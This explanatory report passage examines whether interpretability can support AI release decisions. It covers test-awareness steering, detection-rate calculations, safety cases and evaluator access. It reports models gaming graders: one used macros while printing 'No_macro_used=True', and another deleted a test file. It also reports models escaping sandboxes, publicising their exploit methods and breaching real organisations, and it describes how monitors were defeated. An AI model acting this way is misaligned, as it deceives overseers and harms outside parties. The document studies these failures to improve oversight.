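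Anthropic considered the rate low enough, together with its other evidence, to think that it understood the model's behaviour in unusual situations reasonably well. But the rate is an average, and awareness of being tested was especially common when the audit threatened to shut the model down, gave it great freedom in a high-stakes situation, or let it discover wrongdoing. Auditors most need to see natural behaviour in these situations. The researchers saw no obvious difference in the model's scores there. This is reassuring, but a model that behaved well whenever it thought it might be in a test would produce the same result.

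They also built a direction for test awareness by comparing prompts with and without a statement that the situation was a test. Its readings were noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbaliser's, so at least one of the two methods must be wrong fairly often. Neither has a known error rate.

To check whether awareness of being tested affects behaviour, the researchers audited an early version while suppressing three directions, which represented recognising a test, being sensitive to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. They subtracted a direction at every layer, scaled so that its length at the middle of the model was about a tenth of the length of a typical activation there. Stronger steering began to produce abnormal text. As a control, they steered with unrelated directions, such as one representing the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it.

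Suppressing awareness moderately increased misbehaviour. The largest increase was in cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. Deception increased slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it, and the effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. The model still misbehaved less often overall than the two previous Claude models did without steering. This comparison is probably not biased towards Mythos Preview, since Anthropic had found that similar steering modestly increased misbehaviour in earlier models too.

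The increase may mean that Mythos Preview refuses some harmful requests partly because it recognises a test, or that the steering weakened its caution along with its awareness of being tested. The double effect of the unsafe-code feature suggests the second explanation is possible. The unrelated directions control for general disruption to the model but not for a loss of caution.

The verbaliser's output also suggested that the model sometimes took account of a grader during training. In one task, the model had to avoid macros (small programs inside a document). It used them anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. Its written reasoning did not mention a grader, but the verbaliser's output described a trick to mislead one. In another task, the model deleted a test file instead of fixing the fault it had caused. The verbaliser's output mentioned grading at about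 10% of the tokens, although the autoencoder showed no feature for it.

Anthropic trusts the verbaliser in the second case and suspects that its autoencoder was too small to learn the feature. But the instructions for that task mentioned how the model would earn its reward, so the verbaliser may have been partly describing the prompt. The researchers did not test whether either representation affected the model's behaviour.

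### The weight of the internal evidence

In its risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of the model's own actions contributing to a later catastrophe was very low, but higher than for earlier models. Internal analysis supported this conclusion, but the company relied mainly on monitored use of the model by its own staff, because a model doing real work cannot be responding to a test. The steering experiments were secondary evidence about extreme situations that ordinary work rarely includes.

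Anthropic acknowledges having no direct evidence that steering would reliably expose a model that misbehaves only when it believes a situation is real. It also did not use steering in its most realistic audits, where the model worked with actual software tools on isolated computers.

The rest of the audit can also miss problems. In Anthropic's latest exercise with a planted flaw, the model inserted bugs into code only after several sessions with the same memory file. The audit missed this behaviour, but Anthropic's routine monitoring detected it.

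That monitoring also has gaps, but people have measured some of them. A researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat it. The monitor caught almost all the attacks written by a model but almost none that used the best strategy devised by a person. Anthropic could account for this weakness when estimating the risk, but it had no similar measurement for its readings of Mythos Preview's activations.

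### The breaches disclosed in July 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) identified the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. The April reports assessed neither Opus 4.7 nor Mythos 5, so the breaches test the conclusions about Mythos Preview only indirectly. They are a better test of whether Anthropic had recognised this kind of danger.

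Evaluations normally run in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be cut off from other systems. In one test, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to escape from its sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model gained broad internet access, sent the message and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites.

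Anthropic also reported that outside testers found Mythos Preview very good at escaping from sandboxes with known vulnerabilities or configuration mistakes. The model found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software, so secure configuration was an important safeguard.

In the risk report, Anthropic warned that its sandboxes might sometimes be misconfigured in ways that a model as capable as Mythos Preview could exploit. It added that its routine monitoring of internal use did not cover most evaluations. It kept records of most evaluations, so it could investigate an attack afterwards, but the records would not stop one in progress.

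The conclusion of "very low" risk was about actions that could contribute to a global catastrophe, so the three breaches do not refute it. They show that a company can describe a weakness accurately and still not fix it in time.

Internal analysis would probably not have given a useful warning. A model in a cybersecurity evaluation is supposed to attack something, so features for exploits and bypassing security should be active even when the evaluation is going as intended. Signs that the model thought it was being tested would not have helped much either, because a model that mistook a real company's computers for part of the exercise could show the same signs as one attacking a simulated target.

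It might have been more useful to ask a narrower question, whether the model represented its target as a real organisation. Researchers could try to find a direction for this by comparing real and simulated targets, then check it while an evaluation was running. They would need to know how often it failed and to apply it to the evaluations that Anthropic's monitoring mostly left out. Checking from inside the sandbox whether the public internet was reachable would have been simpler and more reliable.

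In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed one of its judgements to "increased uncertainty" after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

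## How much confidence an approximate analysis can give a release decision

When Anthropic decided how widely to release Mythos Preview, its researchers had readings of the model's activations but no error rates for those readings. A short calculation shows how much a release decision can depend on these rates, although probability theory cannot supply them.

### What a clean result is worth

As an illustration, suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model has a serious hidden flaw. Suppose also that an internal analysis detects 60% of such flaws and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound models.

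Of 1,000 models like this one, 50 would have a flaw and 950 would not. The analysis would flag 30 of the flawed models and 95 of the sound ones. The other 875 would get a clean result, and 20 of those would be flawed. A clean result therefore lowers the chance of a flaw from 5% to 20/875, or about 2.3%. If p is the prior chance, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance of a flaw after a clean result is

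p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The table keeps p at 5% and f at 10% and changes only the detection rate.

| Detection rate | Chance of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 3.9% |
| 60% | 2.3% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 95% | 0.3% |

In the first row, the analysis flags flawed and sound models equally often, so a clean result carries no information.

An alarm is also far from conclusive. At a detection rate of 60%, only 30 of the 125 flagged models (24%) have a flaw. But an alarm usually points to something specific that people can investigate, such as a feature or a transcript. A clean result gives them nothing to follow up, so a developer who overestimates the detection rate may never find out.

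Whether 2.3% is low enough depends on the stakes. Suppose releasing a flawed model would do 30 times as much harm as holding the model back. Release is the better choice if the chance of a flaw is below 1 in 30, or 3.3%. The developer should hold the model back at the original 5% and release it after a clean result, so the analysis changes the decision. If the method actually detects only 30% of flaws, the chance after a clean result is 3.9% and release is a mistake. The method has to detect more than about 41% of flaws for a clean result to justify release. If releasing a flawed model would do 1,000 times as much harm as holding it back, the limit would be 0.1%, and a clean result would not justify release even at a detection rate of 95%.

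### Unknown detection rates and shared blind spots

Researchers seldom know the detection rate for flaws that arise naturally in training. Sheshadri and colleagues measured rates of 51% and 22% for planted flaws. In this example, those rates would give 2.8%, which is below the 3.3% limit, and 4.4%, which is above it.

Showing that a detection rate is high also requires testing the method on many flaws. It has to find 59 out of 59 flaws before a tester can be 95% confident that it detects more than 95% of them, and that confidence applies only to flaws of the same kind.

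Developers could test an analysis on flaws closer to natural ones by saving old versions of their models. When someone finds a serious flaw by other means, analysts who do not know about it could examine the saved version, mixed in with sound ones. With 30 such flaws and a true detection rate of 60%, the typical error in the estimated rate would be about 9 percentage points. The sample would still omit flaws that nobody had found by other means, which may be the hardest to detect.

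Any measured rate also goes out of date. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) concludes that audits of the model give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but that this evidence loses value faster than evidence from audits of a company's security systems or governance. New jailbreaks, prompting strategies and model designs can make an old result irrelevant.

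A second method helps most if it misses different flaws from the first. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of containing a flaw, and two methods each have a 60% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. One clean result lowers the chance of a flaw to 2.3%. If the methods' errors are independent, a second clean result lowers it to 1.0%. If instead both methods miss the same 30% of flaws and each independently detects six sevenths of the rest, each still detects 60% overall, but the second clean result lowers the chance only to 2.0%.

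Different methods of analysis can realistically share a blind spot. If a flaw never becomes active in the test transcripts, a sparse autoencoder and a verbaliser that read activations from those transcripts will both miss it, and so will people who read the transcripts.

Testers can use the overlap between two methods to estimate how many flaws both have missed. Suppose one method finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and six of these are the same. The second method found half of the first method's 12, so if the methods are independent, its 10 flaws are probably about half of the total, which would be about 20. Together the methods found 16, which leaves about four that both missed. If the methods share a blind spot, the true number is higher, because flaws that neither method can detect do not affect the estimate.

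### Internal analysis in safety cases

Engineers in other industries combine many kinds of imperfect evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice to safety-critical engineering and lists uses in cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. The argument starts with a main claim, such as "this model will not cause a catastrophe when our staff use it", and breaks it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence.

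*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes how to assign probabilities to the claims on which a safety case's argument rests. If the argument needs four such claims and each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 20%.

One common argument for releasing a model, called the inability argument, is that the model is not capable of causing the harm in question. Behavioural tests of ability can support this argument. Once a model is capable enough to do harm, the developer has to argue that it will not, or that safeguards would stop it. Internal analysis is more relevant to a claim about what a model will do, because a capable model might behave well only while people are testing it.

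*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists mechanistic evidence and formal methods alongside behavioural tests, comparisons, risk models and expert judgement. It cites six main sources for mechanistic evidence and more than 25 for behavioural tests, so internal analysis is a recognised but small part of safety cases. In Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview, steering experiments were also secondary to monitored use.

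In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues gave a fuller worked example, in which a hypothetical robotics company wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. They considered the risk of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They built on a 2025 Google DeepMind case that used behavioural tests to argue that current models could not scheme effectively.

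Barrett and colleagues worry that a safety case no longer proves that anyone understands the system, because companies work under time pressure and AI can write a coherent document. They want the person responsible for the decision to explain the argument, predict what would happen if conditions changed, and state what they do not understand. They designed tests of these abilities but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

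They also require the case to list its "felicitous falsehoods", the simplifications it relies on, and to argue that each is true enough for the decision. This is a useful way to judge an approximate analysis. For example, the replacement model in circuit tracing is true enough to suggest which features to test in the original model, but probably not to support the claim that a model contains no harmful mechanism.

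OpenAI has begun to adopt safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a long-term aim because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes them harder to write for AI than for aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the first guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but not deployment. They include tracking whether a model recognises tests, with thresholds that block further training.

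### Access for outside evaluators

Outsiders cannot check a developer's internal analysis, or do their own, without access to the model's activations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each of which includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information | When it might be suitable |
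|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Querying the model and versions without safety training, reading its written reasoning | System prompt, list of safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, grey-box | Fine-tuning, control over sampling, token probabilities, responses of safety filters | Detailed descriptions of the developer's own tests | Large gains in capability |
| AL3, white-box | Full activations and gradients, fine-tuning with a custom loss function | Contents of the training data, full internal test reports | Step changes in capability, or a release that depends on the evaluation |

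Evaluators would have at least 20 business days at the first two levels and longer at the third. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In their wider classification, viewing some activations is grey-box access, but the list for AL2 does not include it, so an evaluator at that level could not use a sparse autoencoder or attribution patching. The omission is significant because Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that both techniques can work with access to only certain layers.

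Tlaie and Farrell compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. The main objection to giving evaluators access to a model's internals is security, since someone with activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping the weights on the developer's servers and having evaluators either run approved operations remotely or work on site. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, has proposed a matrix of access types and their risks.

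In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model. That began to change in November, when OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the interpretability company Goodfire will analyse models during training runs and publish its findings, but the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The other three, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, will study covert misbehaviour, monitoring and gaps in OpenAI's tests.

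Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that its agreements with them fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Anthropic has also promised such access, and chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic pays Accenture for this work and already has a business partnership with it. These ties matter because deep access is worth less if the evaluator has reason to avoid an unwelcome conclusion.

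### Whether anyone requires white-box analysis

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, is the most detailed official text on evaluators' access to models. The version in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* commits signatories to give evaluation teams adequate access, including to activations and gradients "as appropriate". Signatories must also give outside evaluators adequate access, but they can do without outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already judged safe or if they cannot find qualified people. The Code also lists a lack of explainability as a possible source of risk, but none of these provisions requires a developer to analyse a model's internals before release.

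Charnock and colleagues interpret the Code as currently requiring at least black-box access. This minimum could change, because the Code ties its standards to best practice and the state of the art. The European Commission has been able to demand access to models since August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In the United States, the White House Accord of September 2026 commits its signatories to independent assessments of their safety controls, but it is voluntary.

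The closest thing to a requirement is an OpenAI monitoring policy from August 2026, introduced after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers read the model's activations at every token it generates and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The policy covers reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol, and all use of tools by its more capable successor, Astra. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the models.

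OpenAI requires this analysis, which is white-box in that it uses activations. But it checks for signs of trouble in what a model is doing at that moment. It is not meant to determine what rule the model has learned, and a model does not have to pass it to be released.

### Four views on how far to rely on internal analysis

People who want proofs can argue from the size of the possible harm. If a release is acceptable only when the chance of catastrophe is below one in 1,000, a method with an uncertain detection rate is not enough. A proof covers inputs that nobody thought to try. A model also cannot undermine it by detecting a test and behaving differently, because the proof is based on the model's weights rather than its answers. Nobody can yet prove a language model harmless, but advocates can reply that much of the danger depends on the simpler software around it. For example, whether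 a program inside a sandbox can reach the internet is a precise question, and engineers may be able to settle it with a proof without understanding the model.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more hopeful about examining the model itself. His 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* compares the test he wants to a medical scan that has a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, including a tendency to deceive. He gave 2027 as the target for reliably detecting most problems. The best argument for this view is that a model that behaves well in a test because it has the intended aims must differ somewhere in its computation from one that behaves well because it has recognised the test. Researchers can look for that difference by recording every activation and repeating a run with a single change, which doctors cannot do with a brain. The test does not have to be perfect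 either. In the example above, raising the detection rate from 60% to 95% makes a flaw about eight times less likely after a clean result. Detection rates for planted objectives are still well below 95%, but the tools are only a few years old.

Neel Nanda, who proposed attribution patching, doubts that any current approach will become that dependable. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues for using internal analysis as one imperfect layer among several. Three independent methods that each detect 60% of flaws would together miss only 6.4%. A weak method can therefore be valuable if it catches flaws that the others miss, and internal analysis can also help explain suspicious behaviour found by another method. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a company's safeguards, using four layers of protection so that if one fails,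 the others can limit the harm. The weakness of this position is that it assumes the methods fail independently. Three methods with the same blind spot could miss far more than 6.4% of flaws, while giving their users more confidence than one method would.

The case for relying mainly on behavioural tests and monitoring is that harm comes from what a model does. Testers can count failures without deciding what an activation means. Monitoring covers real work, which is more varied than any test. In the experiments with planted behaviours, clever prompting did better than examining activations. Ordinary use and monitoring revealed the worst incidents with Mythos Preview. OpenAI wants the industry's first limit on more powerful models to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor them, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

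Behavioural tests have known gaps. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a paper in which Anthropic warns that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. Supporters of such tests can answer that longer, more realistic ones would fix this. Monitoring has a more basic limit, because it can detect an action only once the model has begun to plan or carry it out. That may be soon enough to stop a long intrusion but not a single irreversible command. Monitoring and internal analysis also overlap, since OpenAI's monitoring system itself begins with activations.

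### The empirical questions behind the disagreement

The four views differ partly in how much risk people will accept, but also on questions that experiments could answer.

- **Do detection rates for planted flaws carry over to natural ones?** Amodei's hope depends on this, because planted flaws are the main way to measure progress towards a dependable test. Blind analysis of saved model versions would provide direct evidence.
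- **Do internal and behavioural methods miss the same flaws?** If they usually do, adding layers achieves little. Researchers could find out by running both on the same set of flawed models and reporting which flaws each one missed, as well as how many.
- **How often does a model behave differently because it recognises a test?** If this is rare, behavioural tests deserve most of the weight. The steering experiments on Mythos Preview could not settle this.
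- **Does internal analysis keep working as models become more capable?** A larger model may represent its aims more clearly, or in ways that current tools cannot read. Repeating the same audit on successive models would show the trend.
- **How much of what matters can anyone state precisely?** Each dangerous failure that engineers trace to a property they could have written down and checked, such as a sandbox's connection to the internet, strengthens the case for proofs. Failures that depend on the meaning of a conversation weaken it.
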